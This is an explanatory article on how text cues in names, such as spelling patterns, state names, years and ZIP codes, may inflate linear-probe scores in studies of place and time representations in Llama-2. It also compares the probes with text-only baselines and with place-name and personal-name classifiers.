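# Spelling, digits and other text cues in the datasets used to probe language models for place and time

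## What do space and time probes measure, and how can a name give the answer away?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Probing is a common way to find out what information those numbers contain. A researcher runs many inputs through the model, choosing ones for which some property is already recorded, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher then fits a simple predictor, called a probe, to predict that property from the model's numbers. If the probe does well on inputs that weren't used to fit it, the numbers carry information about the property. Belinkov's (2021) survey, *Probing Classifiers*, dates what were perhaps the first such studies to 2015. Much of the early work looked for information about grammar.

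Later work applied the method to facts about the world. In a prominent case, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used probes on Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news events. The inputs were bare names, titles and headlines, but even such short strings usually contain clues to the answer. The spelling of a town's name may reveal the language of its region, and some of the strings contain the name of a state or a borough. A probe could therefore score well largely because of these clues, rather than because of what the model knows about the place.

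### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model works on tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into them. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. As *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this method starts from a few basic symbols and repeatedly adds a new symbol for a pair that often occurs together, until the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tokenizer that splits every number into single digits, so the model receives the year 2016 as four tokens.

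Place names and personal names are mostly of the rarer kind. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-examined two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets and found that 97% of the names span more than one token, with a median of three. (That count is for the tokenizer of Pythia, another family of open models.)

The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector at every position. A mechanism called attention lets the layer use the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones. An activation is the vector at a given position after a given layer.

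Information moves only forward through the string, so the last token of a name is the first position where the vector can reflect the whole name. Before the first layer, the vector at that position depends only on the last token, so two names that end in the same token have identical vectors. By later layers, the model may have combined the name's tokens and added what it learned about the entity in training.

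### The probe and its score

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets (places in the world, in the United States and in New York City; historical figures; songs, films and books; news headlines), ran every string through Llama-2, and saved the activation at the last token for each layer. For n names and vectors of length d, this gives a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, holds the answers: latitude and longitude for a place, a single date for anything else. The probe is a ridge regression, which looks for the weights W that minimise

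‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and has the exact solution

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the squared error on the training names. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidents of the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training name from a fit to all the others and keeps the λ with the smallest error. For a new name with activation a, the prediction is aŴ, a weighted sum of the numbers in a. Researchers like such simple probes because a weighted sum can do little work of its own.

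The score is R² on held-out names, meaning names that the researchers kept out of the fitting:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

Suppose a probe is tested on three places: Oslo at 60 degrees north, Cairo at 30 and Quito at about 0. Their mean latitude is 30, and the squared distances from it add up to 900 + 0 + 900 = 1,800. If the probe predicts 50, 36 and 10, its squared errors add up to 100 + 36 + 100 = 236, so R² is 1 − 236/1,800, or about 0.87. A predictor that always predicts 30 scores 0, and one that swaps Oslo and Quito scores 1 − 7,200/1,800 = −3. The documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, likewise says that the best score is 1, that always predicting the mean scores 0, and that there is no lower limit.

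For places around the world, the probe on the largest model, Llama-2-70B, reached an R² of 0.91. Even an R² this high leaves room for large errors in kilometres, because latitudes and longitudes vary so much across the globe that rough placement accounts for most of the variance. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to the smallest model. On a subset of the test places where R² was about 0.9, half of the predictions fell within roughly 760 km of the true location.

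### What Gurnee and Tegmark concluded

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network. It scored 0.926 on world places with Llama-2-70B, compared with 0.911 for the linear probe, and the gain was small or absent elsewhere. They took the similar scores as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can read them out.

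Gurnee and Tegmark also drew a larger conclusion about the disputed question of whether language models learn only a mass of superficial statistics or something more like a model of the world. In the 2023 text, they argued firmly for the second view and wrote of "literal world models". The version they presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses the more careful phrase "the basic ingredients of a world model", which Barenholtz quotes.

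Nobody seriously disputes the numbers. Barenholtz obtained 0.87 for world places with the smallest model, compared with 0.88 in the original. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in a reply, *muddles about models*, that he had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the argument. He pointed out that Dallas and Austin turn up in sentences about Texas, and that researchers had recovered rough geography from such patterns with much older techniques. He also noted that the published map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic.

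Gurnee and Tegmark had a related worry. Even if a model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could weight each feature by that country's latitude, add them up, and place each town at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the layout of the globe from the answers in its training data rather than from the model. They tested for this by refitting the probes with whole countries, boroughs or centuries left out.

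They also acknowledged that a good probe score does not imply that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, they studied individual neurons. In one experiment, they fixed the activation of a single "time neuron" in the smallest model, which changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book. The question about names concerns probe scores, and this kind of evidence does not depend on them.

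### How a name gives the answer away

The country-feature worry assumes that the model knows which country a town is in. A more basic possibility is that the spelling of the name indicates where the town is. Consider a predictor that uses no language model and no map. Its training data include Kaliningrad (55°N, 21°E), Belgrade (45°N, 20°E) and Blagoevgrad in Bulgaria (42°N, 23°E). All three names contain "grad", from a Slavic word for a town or fortress. To place Volgograd, the predictor could average the three locations, which gives about 47°N, 21°E. Volgograd is at 49°N, 45°E, so the guess is close in latitude and about 24 degrees off in longitude, but still much better than guessing the middle of the dataset. The predictor can learn in the same way that strings containing "Iowa's" belong in the American Midwest.

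Of the two examples, only "-grad" is a surface-form cue, a feature of spelling or wording that is associated with a place or date without stating it. Another such cue is "San" at the start of a name, which suggests a Spanish-speaking country, Italy or California. Wording can also hint at a date. The historical figures include Blanche of Castile, and names of that form belong mostly to medieval and early modern nobility. One headline has pilgrims arriving in Mecca "Socially Distanced", which all but rules out any year before 2020.

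An explicit marker is a piece of text that gives the answer, or nearly does. One example is "Iowa's" in "Iowa's Dallas County", one of many names that Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote to make clear which place they meant. Another is "Brooklyn" in the name of a New York school. For dates, a headline may contain "2016", or it may mention "President Obama", which in a set of headlines from 2010 to 2020 points to the years up to January 2017. The category has no sharp boundary, since an officeholder's title indicates the date less clearly than a year does. The distinction still matters in practice, because researchers can delete "Iowa's" and keep the name of the county, but they can't remove the Slavic spelling from "Volgograd" without losing the name they want to test.

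To measure what such features are worth, a researcher has to turn the string into numbers without using the model. One way is to count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. Volgograd breaks up as follows:

- 2-grams: Vo, ol, lg, go, og, gr, ra, ad
- 3-grams: Vol, olg, lgo, gog, ogr, gra, rad
- 4-grams: Volg, olgo, lgog, gogr, ogra, grad

That makes 21 n-grams, and Kaliningrad shares six of them (gr, ra, ad, gra, rad and grad). The counts ignore an n-gram's position in the name, so "grad" in the middle of Belgrade counts the same as "grad" at the end of Volgograd. The researcher then replaces the table of activations with the table of counts and fits the same ridge regression. The regression gives each n-gram one weight for latitude and another for longitude, and predicts a name's coordinates by adding up the weights of its n-grams.

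The other common description is the bag of tokens, which records the pieces a tokenizer cuts the text into but not their order, so "Iowa's Dallas County" and "Dallas County's Iowa" come out the same. Depending on its vocabulary, a tokenizer might cut Volgograd into "Vol", "go" and "grad", or just as plausibly into "Vol", "gog" and "rad". Each description captures details the other misses. With the second cut, the bag loses the ending "grad", which the n-grams always include. The bag keeps a long word such as "County" in one piece, while n-grams of up to four characters can only cover it in overlapping fragments. Llama-2's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so 2012 and 2021 both become one 0, one 1 and two 2s in the bag, while a 4-gram preserves the whole year.

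A predictor can score well using these descriptions alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fitted predictors to the 2- to 4-gram counts of the world place names, with no language model involved, and the best reached a held-out R² of 0.61. The probes on Llama-2 reached 0.88 to 0.91. Belinkov had asked more generally what a probing score should be compared with before calling it high or low, and 0.91 is less impressive compared with 0.61 than with 0.

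Both numbers come from held-out names. Holding out names at random guards against a predictor that has merely memorised the answers for its training items. Gurnee and Tegmark went further and kept all the songs or books by one creator on the same side of the split, so that a probe could not date one Stephen King novel from another. But the rule about "-grad" is a real regularity of place names, so it also holds for names the predictor has not seen. When a random tenth or fifth of the names goes into the test set, nearly every test name has relatives in the training set, such as other towns in "-grad" or other counties that begin with "Iowa's". As Barenholtz points out, a random split tests only new items from familiar groups, and a predictor can recognise many of those groups from their spelling.

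## Which of the tested strings state or hint at the answer?

Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets contain 186,669 strings. Some nearly state the answer, but others, such as "Fenway Park", would give almost no hint to a reader who had never heard of the place.

| Dataset | Strings | Example | Typical clues | Items kept on one side of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | states and provinces, words for types of place | no grouping |
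| US places | 29,997 | Riverside County | ZIP codes, state names | no grouping |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | boroughs, numbers | buildings in one complex |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Blanche of Castile | regnal numbers, territories | no grouping |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | creators, numbers in titles | works by one creator |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj | years, officeholders, events | no grouping |

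In the basic set-up, the model receives only the string and a marker for the start of the text. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting a question before the string, such as one asking for the place's latitude and longitude, but this made little or no difference to the scores. The question has the same wording for every item, so it can't hint at any particular answer. Any clues in the text therefore come from the strings.

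### Places around the world

The world places come from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark queried it for populated places, natural places and structures, and matched the results to English Wikipedia articles. They dropped every place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views in 2018–2020, using page views as a rough guide to whether a language model would know the place.

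About 25% of the names, or nearly 10,000, ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Many of these places were obscure or shared their name with other places, so nobody could have located them without the ending. But the probe reads the activation at the last token, which would often have been the name of a state if the ending had stayed. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore moved the state to the front and wrote "Iowa's Dallas County", which ends in "County".

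Moving the state's name to the front of the string does little to hide it. Attention can bring information about Iowa into the vector at "County" from the first layer onwards, and a predictor that counts character n-grams can use "Iowa" equally well at the front or the end.

The possessive may matter more for baselines that use whole words. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging ready-made vectors for its words, and kept apostrophes inside words when splitting the text. If the vocabulary has an entry for "Iowa" but none for "Iowa's", the state drops out of the average, and the baseline could miss a marker that any n-gram count would include.

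On the scale of the globe, a state name is a very strong clue. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given each place's true country, and always answering with that country's average coordinates, would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Iowa is about 500 km wide, so "Iowa's" narrows the location much further than the name of a large country does.

Words for types of place can also be informative. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country, and warned that this could introduce unwanted correlations. A predictor could learn to put anything called a "railway station" near Britain. They also warned that English Wikipedia skews the data towards English-speaking countries. The skew shows up in Barenholtz's counts by continent, which include 3,526 places in Oceania and only 2,406 in Africa. (Those counts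 leave out names with no word in the vocabulary of GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, so they may exaggerate the imbalance.)

### Places in the United States

The US dataset starts with the world dataset's structures and natural places in the United States. Gurnee and Tegmark added colleges from DBpedia, and counties, cities and ZIP codes from a company that compiles census data. They kept only places in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., and removed cities with fewer than 500 people. They also removed ZIP codes with fewer than 10,000 people, apparently except for some with more than 2,000, though the rule's wording is hard to follow.

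ZIP codes are unusual names because they follow a geographical system. The first digit runs from 0 in New England and New Jersey to 9 on the Pacific coast, and the next two narrow the area to a regional mail centre. If the strings are bare five-digit codes, a predictor can learn this system from the training codes and place new ones fairly well. The paper prints no example of a ZIP code string, so it is unclear whether the codes appear alone or with other words.

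A predictor needs the order of the digits to make full use of a ZIP code. The codes 10025 (Manhattan) and 52001 (Dubuque, Iowa) contain the same digits, as do the years 2012 and 2021, so a bag of Llama-2's tokens can't distinguish them, but character n-grams can.

Gurnee and Tegmark handled counties and cities with shared names, such as the 31 Washington Counties in the United States, by deleting places instead of adding the state. They kept the largest place with a given name only if it had at least twice the population of the second largest. Their printed example, "Riverside County", doesn't include the state.

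Some names contain the name of a state anyway, and it isn't always the right one. The University of Iowa is in Iowa, but the larger of the two Nevada Counties is in California. The population rule would keep it in the dataset, since it has about 100,000 people and the one in Arkansas has about 8,000. A predictor that had learned to place "Nevada" in Nevada would misplace the county by a few hundred kilometres, which is a small error on a world map but more noticeable on a map of the United States.

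### Places in New York City

The New York dataset comes from the city government's list of points of interest. It includes schools, places of worship, transit stations, bridges, government buildings and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark removed many entries that only gave the positions of buoys in the waterways.

Most of these places are obscure, and many have names that indicate where they are. Garg points to borough names and numbers as the likely clues. A borough name, such as "Brooklyn" in the name of a school, is a more direct clue than a number. Manhattan's numbered streets count upwards from south to north, so a station on 125th Street must be further north than one on 14th Street. But Brooklyn and Queens have their own numbered streets, and a public school's number is a poor guide to its latitude, so a predictor would have to combine the number with other parts of the name.

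The same word can be far more informative in one dataset than in another. "Brooklyn" and "Bronx" indicate almost the same location in the world dataset, but in the New York dataset, where all places lie within a few dozen kilometres of each other, the difference between them is a large part of what the probe has to predict.

### Historical figures

Gurnee and Tegmark took the dates of people from an existing dataset of notable lives. They selected people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and kept up to 350 of the most famous from each decade. They measured fame by a person's identifier in Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and acknowledged that this measure is imperfect. But Barenholtz found that the death years in the released file run from 935 BC to 2021.

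The limit of 350 per decade spreads the dates out. Barenholtz divided the figures into five groups of almost equal size by year of death. The earliest group covers everyone who died up to 1150, and each of the other four covers between 207 and 235 years. Recent people would probably have dominated the dataset without the limit. Medieval and early modern people instead make up a large share of it, and their names often have forms that later names lack.

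The regnal number in a ruler's name can hint at the date. Louis IX of France died in 1270, Louis XIV in 1715 and Louis XVIII in 1824, so among French kings called Louis a higher number means a later date. The number alone is much weaker evidence, because dozens of dynasties had a ruler numbered "II". A territory in the name can also hint at the date. Castile was a separate kingdom from the 11th century and had become part of a united Spain by the early modern period, so "of Castile" limits the likely dates to a few hundred years.

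These hints don't state a year, but even a rough hint helps a lot because the dates cover almost 3,000 years. Barenholtz found that a predictor given only the century of each death would reach an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Other names, such as "Carl Sagan", contain no number, title or territory that hints at the date.

### Songs, films and books

Gurnee and Tegmark collected works released between 1950 and 2020 from DBpedia, using the same threshold of 5,000 page views as for world places. Most are songs. Many titles are generic, and "It" alone would hardly identify Stephen King's novel to a reader or a model, so Gurnee and Tegmark put the creator's name in front, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody".

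A creator's name usually narrows a work's date to a few decades, since most careers last no longer than that. But a predictor can't learn those decades from the creator's other works, because the split puts all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set.

Titles may also contain numbers, which are unreliable as release dates. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *Blade Runner 2049* in 2017. A text-only predictor that treated such numbers as release years would do worse than one that ignored them.

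### News headlines

The headlines come from a collection that covers about thirty years of the *New York Times*, from which Gurnee and Tegmark took 2010 to 2020. They wanted headlines about events that a reader could place in time, so they applied three filters:

- The article had to appear in the first ten pages of the print edition.
- It had to come from the Foreign, National, Politics, Washington or Obits desk.
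- The headline couldn't contain a question mark.

They describe no step that removes years or other digits, or the names of officeholders or events. The filters may even have made such clues more common, because front-section political news is full of presidents, elections and wars, while a recipe or a book review from the same day would have been harder to date from its words. This makes sense for testing whether a model recognises events, but is less helpful for separating that ability from the use of clues in the text.

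Digits in headlines can also mislead. *Times* obituaries often give the person's age at death, so an "87" usually has nothing to do with the date. A four-digit year is better evidence, although a headline from 2014 may mention the 2016 election.

An officeholder's name narrows a headline's date only to a range, but over eleven years that can be enough for a high score. Suppose the headlines were spread evenly across 2010–2020 and every one named the sitting president. A predictor could then guess the middle of Barack Obama's seven years in this period or the middle of Donald Trump's four. If a cut divides an even spread of dates into shares p and 1 − p, guessing the middle of the correct part gives an R² of 3p(1 − p), which is 0.69 for shares of 7/11 and 4/11. The published probes have an R² of 0.56 with the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.75 with the largest. Real headlines name the president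 much less often. If one in five did, and the predictor guessed the middle of the whole period for the rest, its R² would be about 0.14.

### How many strings contain an explicit marker?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the strings that state or hint at the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark give only one estimate, 25% for world places, and it covers only state and province names. Garg checked that the text-only baselines used exactly the strings the model had received, matching them token for token on all 186,669 rows. This confirms that the rewritten forms, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", were the model's input, but not how many there are.

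Gurnee and Tegmark released the data, so a first count of such strings would be fairly easy. A researcher could search for state names, boroughs, four-digit years and a list of officeholders, but would need to check the results by hand, because "Washington" may be a state, a city, a president or one of many counties. The researcher would also have to decide what to do with ZIP codes and creators' names, which reveal a lot about the answer but are needed to identify the item.

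Without a count of explicit markers, we can't tell how much of a text-only baseline's score comes from them and how much from spelling. A baseline that does well on world places might rely on markers such as "Iowa's" in a quarter of the names, or on Polish and Japanese spellings in the rest. Scoring the marked and unmarked names separately would show which.

### Which splits keep shared clues out of the test?

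A split blocks a clue only if all the strings that share it are on the same side. The entertainment split does this for creators' names. The New York split keeps the buildings of one complex together, such as those of New York University or LaGuardia Airport, so a probe can't place one terminal by copying the location of another. But borough names and numbers appear in many complexes, so a predictor can learn where "Brooklyn" is from the training complexes and apply that to the test ones.

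Garg suggests that this difference may explain two of the text-only scores. Character n-grams reach an R² of only 0.16 on entertainment, possibly because clues learned from one creator's titles don't carry over to another's. The n-grams reach 0.33 on New York despite the grouping.

The other four datasets have no such grouping. Barenholtz's test set of historical figures contains about a fifth of the names. Suppose a fifth of places are also in the test set, and six of the places have names that begin with the same state. If one of the six is in the test set, the chance that the other five are too is about 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,000. Otherwise, the predictor has trained on at least one place from that state. Two rulers of Castile, or two headlines about the same earthquake on consecutive days, can also be split between the training and test sets.

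### Strings in other studies

Other researchers have used strings that reveal more. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, on cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in a public list. They also had to distinguish cities that share a name, so they added the administrative district to every city. The Canadian London became "London, Ontario", and the British one became "London, London, City of". Every string contains a district, compared with about a quarter of the strings in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset.

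Chen and colleagues also kept the names in their original language, as in "São Paulo", although the list offered versions without accents. The accents are a further clue, since "ã" is common in Portuguese and absent from most other languages. They also averaged the activations of all the tokens instead of using only the last token's, so the district's name contributes directly to the probe's input, even in the earliest layers.

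The researchers evaluated the probes by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the cities into ten parts and tests on each in turn. They mention no grouping by district, so other cities in Ontario could help a probe place London. Their account of the data and the linear probes includes neither a version without districts nor a text-only baseline. The closest thing to a text-only baseline is a comparison between layers, in which the predicted maps were better at layer 12 than at layer 0. If layer 0 means the vectors before any processing, their average is close to a bag of tokens, and the improvement suggests that the probe used more than the words in the string. The study focused mainly on the effects of editing the activations, which is a different kind of evidence.

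Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used longer texts, namely State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 and newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models return for a whole text. For the articles, they averaged the vectors of each day's titles and subtitles. Without training a probe, they drew a line from a small group of early texts to a small group of late ones and ranked all the texts by their position along it.

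Such material offers many more clues than a name does. A president's annual speech to Congress discusses current wars, budgets and laws, and often mentions years. With one model, the ranking of the speeches agreed with their true order at a Kendall's τ of 0.79, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that changes in topic, jargon and grammar could explain such results.

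Feuerstein and colleagues used two sets of strings for places. The first contained names alone, and the model put the Statue of Liberty far from New York. They suggest that its many replicas, or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty", may have caused the error. The second contained well-known towns and cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, with the country added, as in "Manhattan, United States". Feuerstein and colleagues report no scores for the same places without the country, so it is unclear how much the addition helped.

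Feuerstein and colleagues masked years, events and people's names and report that they could still recover the chronological order, but they call these results preliminary and give no figures. Their published comparisons are with a random order and with randomly chosen starting texts. These can show that the vectors contain information about dates, but a simple count of the words in the speeches might contain it too.

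## How much about location can be read from the spelling of a name?

Settlers tend to name places in their own language and reuse a few words for a farm, a village or a clearing. The names often outlast the language, so a region can keep a typical beginning or ending for a thousand years. In south-west France, many names end in "-ac", as in Cognac and Bergerac. In Brittany, many begin with "tre-", the Breton word for a populated place. Fize, Moncla and Martins (2021), in *Deep Learning for Toponym Resolution*, use both to show how part of a word can indicate a region. They describe "-ac" as almost exclusive to the south-west, which is slightly too strong, since Carnac and Loudéac are in Brittany.

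The English counterpart is "-by", a Scandinavian word for a settlement. It is common in the Danelaw, the part of northern and eastern England where Danes settled from the 9th century, as in Whitby and Grimsby. *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names* (Dalvean, 2023) counts 391 names ending in "-by" among 18,799 English place names. Later spelling habits have made the ending more uniform. Birkby was spelled "Bretebi" in 1086, but no name in Dalvean's list now ends in "-bi".

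Only about 2% of the English names end in "-by", so a predictor needs other clues for the rest. The letter patterns of the local language can provide many of these clues. Dalvean trained classifiers to distinguish the English names from 84,687 names in ten other places, including France, Norway and ancient Rome. The classifiers used 263 simple features, such as which letter comes third from the end. Although no one specified "-ton", from the Old English for an enclosure, as an ending to look for, nine of the ten names rated most English end in it. The classifiers misclassified 475 of the English names.

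Generic words in a name can also indicate location. "Natuurreserwe" is Afrikaans for "nature reserve", so a place with that word in its name is probably in South Africa or Namibia. Script can be an even stronger clue, since a name in Thai letters is most likely in Thailand. English-language datasets lose that clue because their names are in the Latin alphabet, but the romanization method can leave another. The "hs" in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung suggests Taiwan, because the system used in mainland China never produces it.

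The link between spelling and region is weaker where colonists brought names with them. There is a Boston in Lincolnshire and another in Massachusetts, and Spanish names are common from California to Chile. Personal names spread in the same way. In *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, Ye, Han and colleagues (2017) compared names across African countries and found a close match between Angola and Mozambique, which are on opposite coasts but were both Portuguese colonies.

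Some names are too common to indicate one place. Dalvean deleted every name that occurred in more than one country, because no one could tell from the spelling which country was correct. A researcher predicting coordinates for a real list of places has to keep such names.

### How a regression places a town it has not seen

A small example shows what a regression on n-gram counts does with these clues. Suppose the training data are nine French towns, with accents removed:

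- Cognac, Bergerac and Aurillac contain "ac".
- Trégastel, Tréguier and Trébeurden, all in Brittany, contain "tre".
- Lille, Nantes and Lyon contain neither.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example regression uses only these two n-grams and has no penalty on large weights. The best fit then starts from the average position of Lille, Nantes and Lyon. The weight of "ac" is the average position of the three "ac" towns minus that starting point, and the weight of "tre" is calculated the same way.

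| | Latitude (°N) | Longitude (°E) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| Weight of "ac" | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Weight of "tre" | +0.9 | −5.5 |

Jarnac is not in the training data, but its name contains "ac", so the regression predicts a latitude of 47.9 − 2.7 = 45.2 and a longitude of 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9. This is the average position of Cognac, Bergerac and Aurillac, about 100 km from Jarnac.

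The regression predicts the regional average because it can't distinguish one "ac" town from another, and the average is the single prediction with the smallest squared error for the group. Figeac would get the same coordinates, although it is about 200 km from Jarnac. So would Carnac, which is on the Breton coast, about 400 km from the predicted position.

Trélissac, a town in the Dordogne, contains both n-grams. The regression predicts a latitude of 47.9 − 2.7 + 0.9 = 46.1 and a longitude of 2.1 − 1.2 − 5.5 = −4.6, which is in the Bay of Biscay, more than 400 km from the town. The regression can only add the two weights, whereas a person who knew both patterns might trust the ending over the beginning.

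A real baseline uses far more n-grams. Jarnac alone contains 12 n-grams of two to four letters, and the regression spreads the evidence for the south-west over several of them, including "ac" and "nac". Pieces such as "ar" occur all over France, so they are weak evidence of location and their weights tend to be small. The ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, which pulls predictions towards the middle of the dataset, so a name with no familiar pieces is placed near the overall average.

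### What the name alone yields

Neural networks can learn combinations of letters that a sum of weights can't capture. Adams and McKenzie (2018), in *Crowdsourcing the Character of a Place*, trained a convolutional network, which scans a text for short runs of characters and then for combinations of those runs. Its input was raw bytes, so it could handle any script. One of its tasks was to identify the country of a place in GeoNames, a public database of over 11 million places, from the name alone.

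The dataset contained 3.9 million place names, 100,000 for each of 39 countries. Random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time. The network was right for 70.2% of the names, while four methods based on whole words scored between 49.4% and 50.7%. Adams and McKenzie say this is because prefixes, suffixes and other letter combinations recur across many place names, while few whole words do.

A second test used first-level regions, such as American states, of which there were 98 by the same arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell to 29.3%. The best word-based method reached 25.4%, so the advantage of looking inside words shrank to 3.9 percentage points. Neighbouring regions usually share a language, so spelling does less to distinguish them.

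These figures may be somewhat too high as a measure of how much spelling reveals about location. The names include alternate names for the same place in several languages, and Adams and McKenzie don't say that they kept all the names of one place on the same side of the split between training and test data. A network trained on "Moskva" could recognise "Moskau" as a near copy. But alternate names can also make the task harder, because "Moscou" looks French and the right answer is Russia.

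Identifying the correct country for 70% of names would explain much of the variation in their locations on a world map. Barenholtz's country-average predictor has an R² of about 0.96. If it were given the country for only a representative 70% of the names and predicted the overall average for the rest, its R² would be about 0.7 × 0.96, or 0.67, which is not far from the 0.61 of Garg's n-gram baseline. The comparison is loose because the two sets of names differ and a real predictor would also place some names in the wrong country.

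Spelling can also narrow down a location within one small country. *Modeling Swiss Toponyms with NLP*, a blog post, describes a network trained on about 33,500 Swiss place names to estimate how probable a sequence of letters is at a given position in Switzerland. To locate a name, the author compared its probability at the centres of 2,324 municipalities.

The author tested the model on invented names. The model put "Zwinglikon" between Zürich, Schaffhausen and St. Gallen, where "-ikon" is common, and "Zwingligen" closer to Bern. It also put "Milano" in the far south of Italian-speaking Ticino and "Marseille" in the French-speaking Lower Valais. It had no information about the real Milan or Marseille, so it placed them by how Italian or French the names look. The post has only maps and gives no accuracy on held-out names, so these examples don't show how well the model places names in general.

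### What a second name adds

Fize and colleagues report much higher accuracy, but their network also receives a second place name as context. It is trained to predict the coordinates of the first name, so "Paris" paired with "Dallas" should be placed in Texas. The network cuts each name into overlapping 4-grams, turns each one into a vector, and processes the sequence in both directions. Fize and colleagues trained separate networks for six countries.

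Fize and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 161 km (100 miles) of the true location. Networks trained on names that occur together in Wikipedia scored 0.96 for Great Britain, 0.91 for France, 0.88 for Japan and 0.67 for the United States. The threshold is much easier to meet in a small country, since a circle of that radius has more than a third of the area of Great Britain but only 1% of the area of the contiguous United States. Fize and colleagues attribute the low American score to thin coverage of places in the West and South. Names brought over from Europe or repeated in many states may also have contributed.

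It's unclear how much of this accuracy comes from spelling. Names that occur together in Wikipedia often belong to places near each other, so a network that recognised the second name could put the first one close by. Fize and colleagues report no score for the first name alone. They also split the data by pairs, apparently without keeping each town's pairs together, so a network may have been tested on towns it had seen in training with a different partner. On two standard collections of annotated texts, the French network scored only 0.36 and 0.28, while the British one scored 1.00 and 0.92.

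In a comparison that does bear on spelling, they varied the length of the n-grams for France and measured how often the prediction fell within 100 km of the true location. The proportion was 0.32 with 2-grams, 0.66 with 3-grams, 0.87 with 4-grams and 0.89 with 5-grams. Two letters are seldom specific to a region, while four or five can cover a whole prefix or suffix.

Whole words scored just 0.08, and the word pieces of a standard tokenizer scored 0.11. Word pieces may still be useful for the task, because the network's vectors came from a method that learns from neighbouring pieces, and a name of one or two pieces provides few neighbours to learn from.

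### Names of people

Researchers have studied personal names more systematically than place names because many want to estimate the nationality or ethnicity of people in large databases. Their classifiers show how far spelling can narrow down an origin, though they don't predict coordinates.

Treeratpituk and Giles (2012), in *Name-Ethnicity Classification and Ethnicity-Sensitive Name Matching*, collected 215,672 names from Wikipedia and sorted them into 12 groups by nationality. Their classifier, a logistic regression, adds up weights like the regression above but turns the sums into a probability for each group. Its features include 2- to 4-grams, accented letters and two codes for how a name sounds. It also marks where each word begins and ends, so a final "v" counts differently from one in the middle.

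The classifier assigned 85% of held-out names to the right group. With accents removed, it still got 83% right, so most of the information was in the plain letters. Spelling was more useful than sound for identifying the group. The most informative features included "bh" for Indian names, "sch" for German, "tsu" for Japanese and a surname ending in "v" for Russian.

East Asian names were the easiest. Treeratpituk and Giles measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of a group's names and seldom assigns other names to it. Japanese names scored 0.96, Korean 0.92 and Chinese 0.91. Middle Eastern names did worst at 0.79, mainly because the classifier confused them with Indian names, which include many Muslim ones. French names scored 0.80, and the classifier often mixed up English, French and German. (The paper gives Russian names 0.81, but the other figures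 in the same row imply 0.87, which is what Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Science and Ethnicity*, print in their copy of the table.)

The 85% applies to names from the same source as the training data. When Ye and colleagues tested the classifier on names from email accounts and Twitter, using ten groups, its average F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.75 on Wikipedia names. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) reports that the classifier's accuracy was 68% on academic authors' names.

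Ye and colleagues' own classifier, NamePrism, sorts names into 39 groups and reached an average F1 of 0.81 on names from its own sources. It first looks up the first name and surname among 74 million labelled names. If a name is missing there, it uses a vector learned from 57 million email contact lists, because people often write to others of the same background. It uses spelling, namely the beginnings and endings of names, only if both lookups fail for both the first name and the surname. Its score therefore mostly reflects how many names are already in its data. It too did worse on Ming and colleagues' academics, with an accuracy of 59%.

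### How accuracy falls as the labels get finer

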